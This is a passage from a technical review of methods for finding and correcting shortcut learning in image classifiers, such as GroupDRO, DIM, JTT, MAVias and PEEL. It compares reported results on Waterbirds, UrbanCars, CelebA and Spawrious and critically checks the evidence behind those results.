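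The soft version gives each image a membership *g*ₙ in every subgroup, and these memberships add up to 1. An image's loss ℓ then counts with weight *q*₁*g*₁ + *q*₂*g*₂ + …, and the multiplier for subgroup *n* becomes

**exp(η × average of *g*ₙℓ over all images).**

This formula doesn't reduce to the original one when the labels are hard. If *g*ₙ is 1 inside the subgroup and 0 outside it, the new average equals the subgroup's average loss multiplied by its share of the data. Suppose a rare subgroup has 5% of the images and an average loss of 2, while the other images have an average loss of 0.5. The original rule compares 2 with 0.5 and raises the weight of the rare subgroup. The soft rule compares 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 with 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and raises the weight of the common one. Dividing by the average of *g*ₙ would fix this. The flaw should do little harm on CIFAR-100, where the true subgroups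 are equally large, but it may matter for images with a flipped shortcut, which are usually rare.

### A separate head for each subgroup

*Domain-independent training* gives the network several final layers, called heads, which share the earlier layers. Each head is trained on one subgroup. On Waterbirds, one head could be trained only on birds over water and another only on birds over land. The background is the same in all of a head's training images, so it can't help separate the classes.

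In the soft version, the output during training is a weighted sum of the heads' outputs, *g*₁*p*₁ + *g*₂*p*₂ + …. At test time nobody knows an image's subgroup, so the network averages all the heads. A negative weight would train a head to give the wrong answer, so DIM's scores need rescaling first. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they rescale them.

How subgroups from different classes are combined also matters. Zhang and colleagues use five groups for CIFAR-100, which has 20 classes with five subgroups each, or 100 subgroups in total. They apparently put subgroup 1 of every class into one group, subgroup 2 into another, and so on. A group could then contain both beavers and wardrobes, which share no cue for a head to ignore. GroupDRO would have to raise or lower the weight of both together, even if the classifier does badly on beavers and well on wardrobes. For Breeds, they report 13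 groups, the number of classes, although each class has ten subgroups.

### DIM's results

DIM adds images by scoring an outside collection along the biased directions and picking the highest-scoring ones. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues take the top 20% for the two biased subgroups. For comparison, they also select images using the single direction per class that Jain and colleagues' method finds.

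Just Train Twice (JTT), another method in the comparison, needs no subgroup labels for training. It trains a first network briefly, then trains a second network with more weight on the training images that the first one misclassified. Zhang and colleagues train the first network for ten epochs. They then set the number of times each misclassified image is repeated to the size of the training set divided by the number of errors. With 2,500 errors among 50,000 images, each misclassified image appears 20 times, so these images make up just over half of the second network's training data.

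The table shows test accuracy in percent. The subgroup columns give accuracy on the worst or second-worst true subgroup of each class, averaged over the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100, worst | CIFAR-100, second | CIFAR-100, overall | Breeds, worst | Breeds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 24.8 | 33.6 | 44.4 | 52.4 | 72.7 |
| JTT | 26.9 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| GroupDRO, labels from Jain and colleagues | 26.7 | 34.5 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 76.9 |
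| GroupDRO, hard DIM labels | 27.2 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 66.8 | 80.7 |
| GroupDRO, soft DIM labels | 27.2 | 38.4 | 49.8 | 69.4 | 82.5 |
| Separate heads, soft DIM labels | 26.8 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 86.7 |
| Added images, Jain and colleagues | 33.7 | 41.9 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 89.7 |
| Added images, DIM | 35.6 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 72.5 | 89.7 |

Adding images works best, but a single direction gives most of the benefit. The single-direction method improves the worst CIFAR-100 subgroup by 8.9 points, compared with 10.8 for DIM, and the worst Breeds subgroup by 19.2 points, compared with 20.1. Using three DIM directions instead of five lowers the average of the two worst CIFAR-100 subgroups only from 40.4% to 39.2%.

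There is also no comparison with the same number of random extra images, which would probably help too. The published figures do allow a rough check. The true subgroups have equal numbers of test images, so the accuracy on the stronger subgroups follows from the overall accuracy. If a method targets weak subgroups, they should gain more than the strong ones. The gains over standard training, in percentage points, are:

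| Method | CIFAR-100, two weakest | CIFAR-100, other three | Breeds, five weakest | Breeds, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 1.6 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| GroupDRO, soft DIM labels | 3.6 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Added images, Jain and colleagues | 8.6 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 14.5 |
| Added images, DIM | 11.2 | 9.7 | 21.3 | 12.7 |

On CIFAR-100, images chosen with one direction help strong and weak subgroups equally, as random images might. Images chosen with DIM help the weak subgroups slightly more. Soft GroupDRO helps the strong subgroups almost twice as much as the weak ones, the opposite of its purpose. On Breeds, it helps the weak subgroups more, as intended, although they also have more room to improve.

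The CIFAR-100 baseline is suspiciously low. A standard network reaches only 44.4% accuracy on the 20 broad classes, whereas a ResNet-18 adapted to such small images usually gets about 75% on the harder task of choosing among all 100 fine categories. The baseline has therefore been poorly trained, and almost any change might improve it. The Breeds results also suggest a weak baseline. Correcting a bias usually lowers overall accuracy slightly, as it does on Waterbirds, but on Breeds separate heads raise it by 14 points without any new images. The optimiser may be part of the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues describe training the ResNet-18 with SGD and the comparison methods with Adam.

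On the worst Breeds subgroup, JTT gains 12.3 points, compared with 17.0 for soft GroupDRO. On both datasets, JTT also does slightly better on the worst subgroup than GroupDRO with labels from the single-direction method. Discovered subgroups therefore have to be fairly good before using them works better than simply repeating misclassified examples during training, as JTT does.

The reported precision is hard to believe. Each CIFAR-100 subgroup figure is based on 2,000 test images, yet the standard-training figure of 24.8% varied by only 0.09 points, or about two images, over five training runs. Networks trained from scratch normally vary much more. The full CIFAR-100 results also have identical rows for EIIL and for GroupDRO with Domino's labels, which suggests a copying mistake.

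### Why the choice of subgroups matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, test how the choice of subgroups affects the outcome of mitigation. In one of their datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and a pacemaker is the misleading cue. The presence of a pacemaker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other, but in the test set it agrees in half the images for both. They built datasets with the same structure from handwritten digits, CelebA faces and online comments, and trained 306 models with different groupings.

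A classifier that relies on the pacemaker can look as if it has a problem with sex. In the version with digits, accuracy on the test set differed by 19 points between the two values of the second attribute, which plays the role of sex, and by less than one point between the two values of the cue. A developer might respond by balancing the second attribute. The table shows what happened, averaged over GroupDRO and a method that samples all groups equally:

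| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the weaker value of the second attribute | Gap between its two values |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| cue | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| cue, label and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| cue and label, with half of the annotations wrong | 74.1% | 5.6 points |
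| random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

The proportions in the training data explain most of this. Across the training set, the pacemaker agrees with the diagnosis 87.5% of the time. Reweighting the two sexes can only move this figure between 80% and 95%. Grouping by pacemaker alone doesn't help either, because the agreement is 87.5% both in images with a pacemaker and in images without one. Bringing it down to 50% requires grouping by both pacemaker and diagnosis. Even then, 80% of the images where the two disagree come from one sex, which is why adding sex as a third property helps a little more. Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data, and this closeness correlated strongly with performance (absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.97).

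Domain-independent training uses different groups. Grouping by the cue alone is enough, because a head that learns only from patients with pacemakers cannot use the pacemaker to separate the classes. Training this way raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 on the chest X-rays.

These results support DIM's choice to search one class at a time. In the digits example, a classifier that follows the cue completely gets half of the images right for each value of the cue, so the cue appears harmless when the classes are examined together. Within a single class, the classifier gets every image right for one value and every image wrong for the other. The results count against pooling subgroups from all classes into five groups, if DIM does this, because GroupDRO then loses the combination of cue and label that it needs. DIM also judges whether a subgroup is biased by accuracy alone, but Alloula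 and colleagues show that low accuracy is not a sufficient reason to train on a subgroup.

In the study, GroupDRO and equal sampling performed worse once more than 10% of the cue-and-label annotations were wrong, but they still beat standard training. Randomly splitting the correct groups into smaller ones made little difference, so a search that returns too many subgroups may do less harm than one that misses the cue. However, these experiments had only one misleading cue. Li and colleagues found that when GroupDRO had labels for only one of the two cues in UrbanCars, the classifier relied more on the other.

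### Discovering and correcting in one procedure

DIM discovers subgroups once, from a trained classifier, whereas *DebiAN*, by Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), alternates between discovery and correction. A second network, the discoverer, divides the images of each class into two groups so that the classifier's confidence in the right answer differs as much as possible between them. The classifier then trains with more weight on the group where it does worse. As one difference shrinks, the discoverer can move on to another, so the method can in principle correct several biases using only two groups at a time. However, the classifier may return to an earlier shortcut while it is correcting a later one.

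*ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), searches a trained classifier's embedding space for features that lead to the same prediction for images of different classes, then retrains the classifier so that its predictions no longer depend on them. This needs no subgroup labels, but the features have no names, so a person cannot easily check whether they are legitimate.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, also use the classifier's own embeddings. Their method, PRUSC, sorts the training images into eight clusters, assuming that shortcuts cause much of the clustering. It then extracts a smaller network from the trained one by learning a mask that removes about half of the weights, while the weights themselves stay fixed. The loss favors masks that bring together images of the same class from different clusters and push apart images from the same cluster. Finally,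 the smaller network trains for a few epochs on a class-balanced subset of the data that includes every image whose cluster is dominated by another class.

On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, Le and colleagues checked six attributes that might act as shortcuts. For each one, they measured accuracy on the combination of hair colour and attribute that was rarest in the training data. The table shows four of the six:

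| Attribute | Standard training | GroupDRO, gender labels only | PRUSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | 48.5% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| no beard | 42.3% | 86.0% | 92.1% |
| heavy makeup | 79.0% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| young | 88.2% | 89.8% | 90.5% |

This is weaker evidence about several biases than it looks, because the first three rows may largely reflect one shortcut. GroupDRO had labels only for gender, yet its accuracy for "no beard" rose by 44 points, because beards and gender are closely related. The table also doesn't show that, for "young", the lowest accuracy over all four combinations fell from 88.2% with standard training to 82.0% with PRUSC, because a different combination became the worst.

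### MAVias and open-vocabulary tags

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) does not use subgroups. An image tagger with a vocabulary of 4,585 words lists what each training image contains. For a photograph of a dog, the tags might include "leash", "driveway" and "grass". A language model, GPT-4o, picks out the tags unrelated to the class, and a version of CLIP turns them into one embedding per image.

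During training, a small extra layer converts this embedding into class scores. MAVias adds these to the scores of the main network and trains both on the sum:

**total scores = main scores + tag scores.**

The method uses the tag scores during training and discards them afterward. They help because they make the main network learn mostly from images whose irrelevant tags suggest the wrong class. With two classes, an image's influence on the network is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*), where *m* is the margin of the total scores. Suppose the main network is still undecided, and the tags alone give a margin of 4 when they agree with the label and −4 when they do not. This factor is then 0.018 for an image with the usual background and 0.982 for one with a misleading background, about 55 times as large. An extra term in the loss keeps the two sets of scores at comparable sizes. Without it, worst-group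 accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% to 89.4%.

Each image has its own tags, so MAVias does not need to count or separate biases. In UrbanCars, the tag scores alone correctly classified 98% of urban cars when both the background and the object were urban, between 54% and 67% when one of them was rural, and none of the ten cars when both were rural. Those ten cars therefore have the strongest influence on the main network. For each kind of image, the table compares MAVias with the best earlier result from a method that does not use labels for the cues. The figures are percentage-point drops in accuracy relative to a test set with the same mix of images as the training data.

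| Flipped cue | Best earlier method | Its drop | MAVias |
|---|---|---|---|
| background | JTT | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| object | DebiAN | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| both | JTT | 40.1 | 6.7 |

The last row is the strongest result in this section for a classifier with two known biases. JTT does fairly well when only the background is flipped but badly when both cues are, so testing one cue at a time would have made it look much safer than it is.

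The planted cues in UrbanCars suit the method, because backgrounds and objects such as cows are easy to tag. A cue that the tagger has no word for would go uncorrected. When Sarridis and colleagues cut the tagger's vocabulary to 20% of its original size, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 79.4%, compared with 91.1% at 30%. On UrbanCars, GPT-4o recognised only 72% of the tags that people considered relevant to the type of car, so MAVias treated some core features as irrelevant.

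Sarridis and colleagues also tested ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes and no planted cues. When they replaced each background with one from a random class, MAVias reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for standard training and 85.6% for DebiAN. Accuracy on the original photographs fell from 97.7% to 96.9%. MAVias also scored much higher on groups defined by whether an image contained a biased tag, but those tags came from MAVias, so the UrbanCars and ImageNet-9 results are fairer evidence.

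### Retraining with very few exceptions

In many medical datasets, only a few images contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recreated this situation with nine datasets. All but one had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They compared GroupDRO using the true groups with GroupDRO using groups found by SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction.

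SpRAy gave usable groups for only five of the nine datasets, and even then a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand. In one set of faces with a planted watermark, it assigned 30 images to a minority group, and only 20% of them belonged there. In others it grouped images by a black bar or by background colour instead of the intended cue. Those may be real shortcuts too, but the study had no labels to check them. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups:

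| Dataset | Before correction | GroupDRO, true groups | GroupDRO, SpRAy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic squares, two minority groups | 51.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| synthetic squares, one minority group | 68.1% | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| smiling faces, two minority groups | 51.3% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| tumour tissue, one minority group | 75.4% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% |

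Even retraining on the true groups helps only moderately. One reason is that Delzer and Bender applied GroupDRO to networks that had already been trained. Most of these networks had memorised the minority images, so the losses that GroupDRO uses to set its weights were close to zero. The discovered groups sometimes do better than the true ones, probably because of chance in choosing the final model.

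CFKD, which generates edited versions of the training images, had the highest average accuracy on six of the study's nine datasets. It needs no group labels but does need a teacher to judge whether an edit has changed the true class. In these tests the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. Bender is also the lead author of CFKD. Each dataset had only one intended cue, so the study does not show how well any of these methods works with several.

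### Labels that enter through the validation set

A method that trains without subgroup labels can still need them to choose its settings. Developers usually train many versions of a network with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set. If they judge the versions by worst-group accuracy, they need to know which group each validation image belongs to. Le and colleagues list four methods (CNC, DEDIER, SELF and SPARE) that use group labels only for this purpose. Alloula and colleagues point out that JTT also needs some group labels to choose its settings.

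Such labels help only if they cover the right cue. A developer who knows about the background cue in UrbanCars but not the object cue would pick the version that does best on flipped backgrounds, and that version may rely heavily on the object. Developers cannot create these labels when they don't know the biases.

A validation set can also help without group labels. In Waterbirds, half of each class in the validation set appears over water and half over land, so a network that relies on the background scores lower on ordinary validation accuracy. Le and colleagues illustrate this by retraining only a network's last layer on a class-balanced set of images. When they drew those images from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 75.5%, hardly better than the 74.9% of standard training. Other researchers used images from the validation set and got 92.6%. Part of that difference may arise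 because the network had not memorised the validation images. However, building a validation set with balanced backgrounds requires knowing about the background bias in the first place.

Small validation sets can also make a poor network look perfect. With two images in a minority group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that recognises 30% of such images has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 85%. On the follicle images, Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy was almost useless for choosing between versions of one correction method when the groups came from SpRAy.

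In their comparison on tagged groups, Sarridis and colleagues choose the training epoch using only overall accuracy, which requires no subgroup labels. Zhang and colleagues stop training their CIFAR-100 and Breeds networks based on validation loss, which doesn't require subgroup labels either. But they also searched for the best settings for JTT and other comparison methods, and they do not say whether they used accuracy on the true subgroups to guide that search.

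## Mitigation by editing images

Reweighting can only reuse images that a dataset already contains, and few or none of them may have every spurious cue flipped. Editing can create the missing combinations. If a program replaces the background behind every car with a random one and keeps the label, the background stops predicting the label. This works only if someone knows which cues to change and the edits leave the car unchanged.

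### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble to correct several known shortcuts at once. The developer supplies one type of edit, or *augmentation*, for each shortcut. For UrbanCars, one type swaps in a background from the other class, and the other swaps in an object from that class.

The network has one shared body and several output layers, which each learn from only one type of image: unedited images, images with swapped backgrounds, or images with swapped objects. Another layer learns to recognise which type of edit an image contains, and its probabilities weight the other layers' scores. Suppose a goldfish photograph has a watermark. The layer for unedited images gives "carton" a score of 3, and a layer trained on watermarked images gives it −2. Equal weights would produce a combined score of 0.5, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would produce −1.5.

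The table shows results on UrbanCars. The last three columns give the drop in percentage points from the accuracy in the first.

| Method | Accuracy on the training mix | Background flipped | Object flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, labels for both cues | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Separate heads, labels for both cues | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
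| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Separate heads lose the least accuracy when both cues are flipped, but their accuracy is lower to begin with. Last Layer Ensemble correctly classifies 90.8% of images with both cues flipped, against 89.4% for separate heads.

The method needs no labels for the cues in its training images, but users must specify the types of shortcut. For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, which requires labels for both cues. MAVias comes close to the method on all three drops without requiring users to specify the types.

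### Conflicts between augmentations

A simpler design would pool all the edited images and train one output layer on them. Li and colleagues argue that augmentations can conflict, because an edit that weakens one shortcut may strengthen another. They tested this on ImageNet by retraining only the output layers of a ResNet-50. The first column of results shows how much accuracy on cartons rises when a watermark is added, and the other columns show drops in accuracy. All values are in percentage points, and smaller is better.

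| Edits used in training | Carton gain | Watermark, all classes | Redrawn texture | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| texture | 36 | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| background | 36 | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| watermark | 14 | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| all three, one output layer | 18 | 6.7 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| all three, separate layers, equal weights | 36 | 17.8 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
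| Last Layer Ensemble | 10 | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Texture augmentation redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. This disguises the surface of the carton but keeps the outlines of the watermark, and can even make them stand out more. Li and colleagues say this is why the carton gain rises from 30 to 36 points. But the rise amounts to only three of the 50 carton images, and the watermark's effect across all classes hardly changed.

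The row for one output layer is better evidence of a conflict. Each edit works less well in the pool than alone (smaller is better): the carton gain is 18 points instead of 14, the texture drop is 66.8 instead of 64.0, and the background drop is 5.1 instead of 4.7. Pooling still beats using no edits on every measure in the table, so the edits weaken each other but don't cancel out.

Weighting the separate layers equally removes most of their benefit against watermarks. The method therefore depends on recognising what is unusual about an image, and it has no output layer for a shortcut that nobody listed.

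### PEEL step by step

PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), which Alavi introduced in November 2026, trains a single network and tests each type of edit before using it:

1. **Propose** candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. **Edit** held-out images. A *validator*, usually another model, rejects results in which the core feature seems to have changed.
3. **Evaluate** each type of edit by how much it changes the classifier's margin on average, in either direction. Keep the types with a significantly larger effect than harmless edits such as mirroring or cropping.
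4. **Audit** 50 accepted images of each remaining type. Discard the type if the upper 95% confidence bound on its share of bad edits exceeds 15%. Three bad images out of 50 just pass, and four fail.
5. **Learn** by retraining the network from its original starting weights, with the kept edits applied at random to every training image. An extra loss term penalises different predictions for the original and edited versions.
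6. **Repeat** with the new network until no new type of edit passes.

Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with two cues. The background agrees with the label in 95% of training images, and a stock-photo watermark agrees in 90%. The candidates included a deliberately bad edit, which replaces the bird with one of the other class but keeps the label. In one run, the changes in margin were:

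| Edit | Round 1 | Bad images in audit | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the bird | 9.39 | 50 of 50 | 14.42 |
| replace the background | 3.04 | 0 of 50 | already in use |
| add or remove the watermark | 1.54 | 0 of 50 | already in use |
| strongest harmless edit | 0.86 | not audited | 0.92 |

The bad edit has the largest effect because it changes the bird, which a good classifier should respond to. Ranking by effect therefore favours the most harmful edits, and PEEL relies on the validator and the audit to remove them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 98.2% with the audit, but was 85.6% without it. Here the audit could check edits against the truth because Alavi had assembled the images from parts. On ordinary photographs, a person or a second model must check the edits, and the confidence bound does not account for their mistakes.

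Measuring the margin in step 3 also mattered. In a test with eight planted cues, changing one cue rarely altered the predicted class, because the other seven were enough to keep it the same. A version of PEEL that counted changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs, while the version that measured margins found all eight in every run.

### The margin rule in deep networks

These experiments also test Alavi's margin rule, which predicts that covering one shortcut lowers accuracy where it had been compensating for another. The two-cue Waterbirds results follow this pattern:

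| Cues covered | Only background flipped | Only watermark flipped | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| both | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.2% |

Covering the watermark lowered performance by 5.7 points on images where only the background was flipped. The background's effect on the network's score rose from 4.4 to 5.0, but the bird's effect rose from 9.3 to 11.2, so the background's effect fell slightly relative to the bird's.

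In the test with cats, dogs and four cues, Alavi trained networks with all 16 possible sets of covered cues. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered cue had indicated the correct class and another cue, still uncovered, was flipped.

Groups whose flipped cues were all covered already were predicted not to change, but they lost 8.5 points. The rule assumes that the core feature is intact, but many of these tiny animals are hard to recognise, and the remaining cues had been helping. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on the ordinary mix from 99.2% to 73.0%. A developer who expects the cues to stay reliable in use might reasonably reject this trade-off.

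Editing also outperformed reweighting in the four-cue test. The reweighting methods GroupDRO and JTT reached worst-group accuracies of only 34.4% and 0.2%, because the hardest combinations were almost or entirely absent from the training set.

### False accepts

A *false accept* is an edited image that passes the validator even though its core feature has changed. If an editor turns a gull into a sparrow and the label stays "waterbird", training on the image leads the network to ignore the bird.

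Alavi calculates how many such images a linear classifier can tolerate. Suppose the core feature is right with probability *p*, and a share δ of the training images are false accepts. The core feature then agrees with the label with probability *p* − δ(2*p* − 1). Let *R* be the sum of the log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts, and let σ(*R*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*R*)) turn it back into a probability. The classifier gets every group right as long as the core feature is more reliable than the uncovered shortcuts combined, which means

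**δ < (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1).**

The validator can make fewer false accepts when some shortcuts are left uncovered. If *p* is 0.99 and one uncovered shortcut is right 90% of the time, the limit is 0.09/0.98, or 9.2%. Covering that shortcut makes *R* zero and raises the limit to 50%. If a second shortcut that is right 95% of the time is also left uncovered, σ(*R*) is 0.994 and the classifier fails even without false accepts.

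Alavi checked this by adding false accepts to the two-cue Waterbirds data at known rates. The worst-group accuracies were:

| False accepts | Only background covered | Both cues covered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |

When only the background is covered, 5% false accepts cancel the whole gain from editing. The formula had predicted limits of 10% and 50%, which were too high. Only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, and this imbalance adds to the core feature's handicap. Accounting for the imbalance gives limits of 3% and 21%, close to where the networks fail, but Alavi made this correction after seeing the results. In the four-cue test, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp limit.

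The bottom-right figure of 78.9% overstates the network's performance. The network classifies every bird as a landbird, and it scores this high because the groups in this test combine both classes.

The extra loss term makes the problem worse because it penalizes different predictions before and after an edit, even when the edit has changed the bird. With only the background covered, removing the term raised worst-group accuracy at 5% false accepts from 63.4% to 69.6%.

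In the most extreme case, a single false accept can make a classifier fail on a whole group. Suppose every training image has a watermark that reliably indicates its class, and an edit puts a landbird into an image with the waterbird watermark and the label "waterbird". In use, a real landbird with that watermark looks the same to the classifier but should get the opposite label, so a classifier that fits the false accept will misclassify the real bird. In a linear simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights prevented this, because the classifier then did not have to fit every example.

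PEEL also calculates an upper bound on the final network's error, using the audit to allow for false accepts. On two-cue Waterbirds, the bound was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound covers images with one edit at a time, so it does not apply to the group with both cues flipped.

### What the exact edits supply

In basic PEEL, a person lists the candidate edits. In the mistake-driven version, a language model instead draws hypotheses from the classifier's mistakes, such as "a forest background". This version then needs a way to carry out the edit.

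With *exact* edits, a language model matches each hypothesis to one of three operations (swapping the background, toggling the watermark or swapping the nearby object) or answers that none fits. These operations come from the benchmarks, so the method chooses from a short list that already contains the right answers. Across nine runs, 89 first-round hypotheses matched an operation and the margin test rejected none of them, so all the filtering in that round came from matching hypotheses to the list.

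The exact edits also cut out the bird or car precisely and paste it onto the same types of scenes as in the test set, so the network trains on images made in almost the same way as the test images. This is a good way to measure what full coverage can achieve, but ordinary photographs aren't made by a procedure that the edits could copy.

With *generated* edits, the method must work without the list. One model finds the main object, an image generator repaints the area outside it, a vision–language model acts as validator, and two more models perform the audit.

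### Spawrious and the six-benchmark comparison

Alavi's comparison includes two tests from *Spawrious*, a benchmark for which no exact edits exist. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built it by using an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. They used a captioning model to help remove pictures without a dog.

In the *one-to-one* test, each breed has its own usual background. In the hard version, between 87% and 97% of training bulldogs are in a jungle and the rest are on a beach, but all the test bulldogs are in mountains, where most training dachshunds were. In the *many-to-many* test, two breeds share two backgrounds. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow, while labradors and corgis appear only in mountains and deserts. The test set swaps these pairs of backgrounds. The background narrows the choice to two breeds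 but can't determine which one is shown. No training image breaks the pattern, so a method has no exceptions to reweight.

Spawrious varies only the background, so it tests a more complex correlation rather than several different cues in one image. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, using the hard versions of both Spawrious tests.

| Method | Two-cue Waterbirds | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
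|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | not run | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| GroupDRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| PEEL, hand-listed exact edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | none exist | none exist | none exist |
| PEEL, mistake-driven, exact edits | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | none exist | none exist | none exist |
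| PEEL, mistake-driven, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

Exact edits beat GroupDRO and DFR, which use group labels (PEEL and ShortcutProbe do not), on all three benchmarks where such edits are possible. On UrbanCars, exact edits also left almost no gap for either cue, whereas JTT reduced the background gap to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Alavi did not run Last Layer Ensemble or MAVias. The published figures for those two methods are not directly comparable with these results, because Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars, and standard training had smaller gaps in the rebuilt version than in the original study. Alavi also did not tune the competing methods, some of which have scored higher elsewhere.

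Generated edits are the fairer test of correcting unknown biases, and they perform much worse. They improve on standard training on five of the six benchmarks, but ShortcutProbe, which uses no edits, beats them on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. Part of its advantage may come from retraining on validation images, which have balanced cues in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In Spawrious, the validation images repeat the training pattern, and ShortcutProbe gains nothing. But balance can't fully explain the advantage, because ShortcutProbe also does well on CelebA, where the validation set is not balanced.

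Editing's advantage is clearest on the many-to-many test, where it beats even the methods that use group labels. The reason for the gain is less clear. In the first of three runs, two of the four confirmed hypotheses concerned the background, and the other two concerned whether the dog was running or standing.

### Why generated edits fall short

The editor rarely damaged the main object. On the bird and car datasets, it altered the bird or car in at most 0.3% of the edited training images. But most of the accepted edits left the type of background unchanged.

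Edits can fail by altering the object or by changing too little, and reducing one kind of failure increases the other. An editor that was free to change the whole picture redrew the object in at least 75% of cases, and the validator accepted many of the results. Protecting the object solved that problem but left many edits that changed too little. None of the three editors in a pilot study could reliably add or remove a watermark.

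An edit that doesn't change the image leaves the shortcut in place. In the linear model, suppose a background agrees with the label 95% of the time and editing gives only 30% of the images a truly random background. The agreement then falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%, or 81.5%, and the shortcut's log-odds fall from 2.94 to about 1.48, so it keeps about half its salience.

The UrbanCars result also varied widely, from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs. In the first run, repainting the background often unintentionally removed or replaced the nearby object too. That reduced the object gap to 2.8 points, although the background gap remained at 12.1 points.

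On CelebA, the 42.8% figure is an average over three runs. Two of them discarded every edit and returned the original classifier. The third retrained the network and reached 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. Its two surviving hypotheses concerned beards and sports stadiums. Alavi suggests that editing beards may have disturbed the hair region of the image, but did not test this.

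A search without any list of edits did no better. Alavi trained a network to generate edits that would change the classifier's prediction, with CLIP as the validator. In tests on animal images whose core feature was known, these edits often painted over the animal, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of the edits that had altered the animal. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose only from 20.0% to 24.0%. When a perfect validator replaced CLIP, the search found almost nothing useful. A better validator would therefore not be enough without information about which changes are natural.

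### Other work on generated edits

CFKD, which did well in Delzer and Bender's nine-dataset comparison, starts from the classifier's decision instead of a named cue. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) combines it with a new image editor, DiDAE. The editor changes an image to push the classifier towards another class, and a teacher checks whether the core feature has changed. If it has not, the classifier was responding to something else, and the image is added to the training set with its original label. Otherwise the image is discarded. Nobody has to list the shortcuts, but a teacher who overlooks a change in the core feature keeps an image that should have been discarded. Delzer and Bender add that an edit should ideally change only one concept, which is hard to achieve. If the background and a nearby object change together, the result does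 not show which one the classifier used.

Two September 2026 studies of chest X-rays each deal with one cue. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) concerns classifiers that use the view of the X-ray as a shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs. As the planted correlation became stronger, changing the view altered more predictions, while the effect of mirroring and small colour changes stayed steady. The study tests the retrained classifiers with a different generator from the one that made the training images, because a classifier could otherwise pass by learning to ignore one generator's artefacts while still relying on the view.

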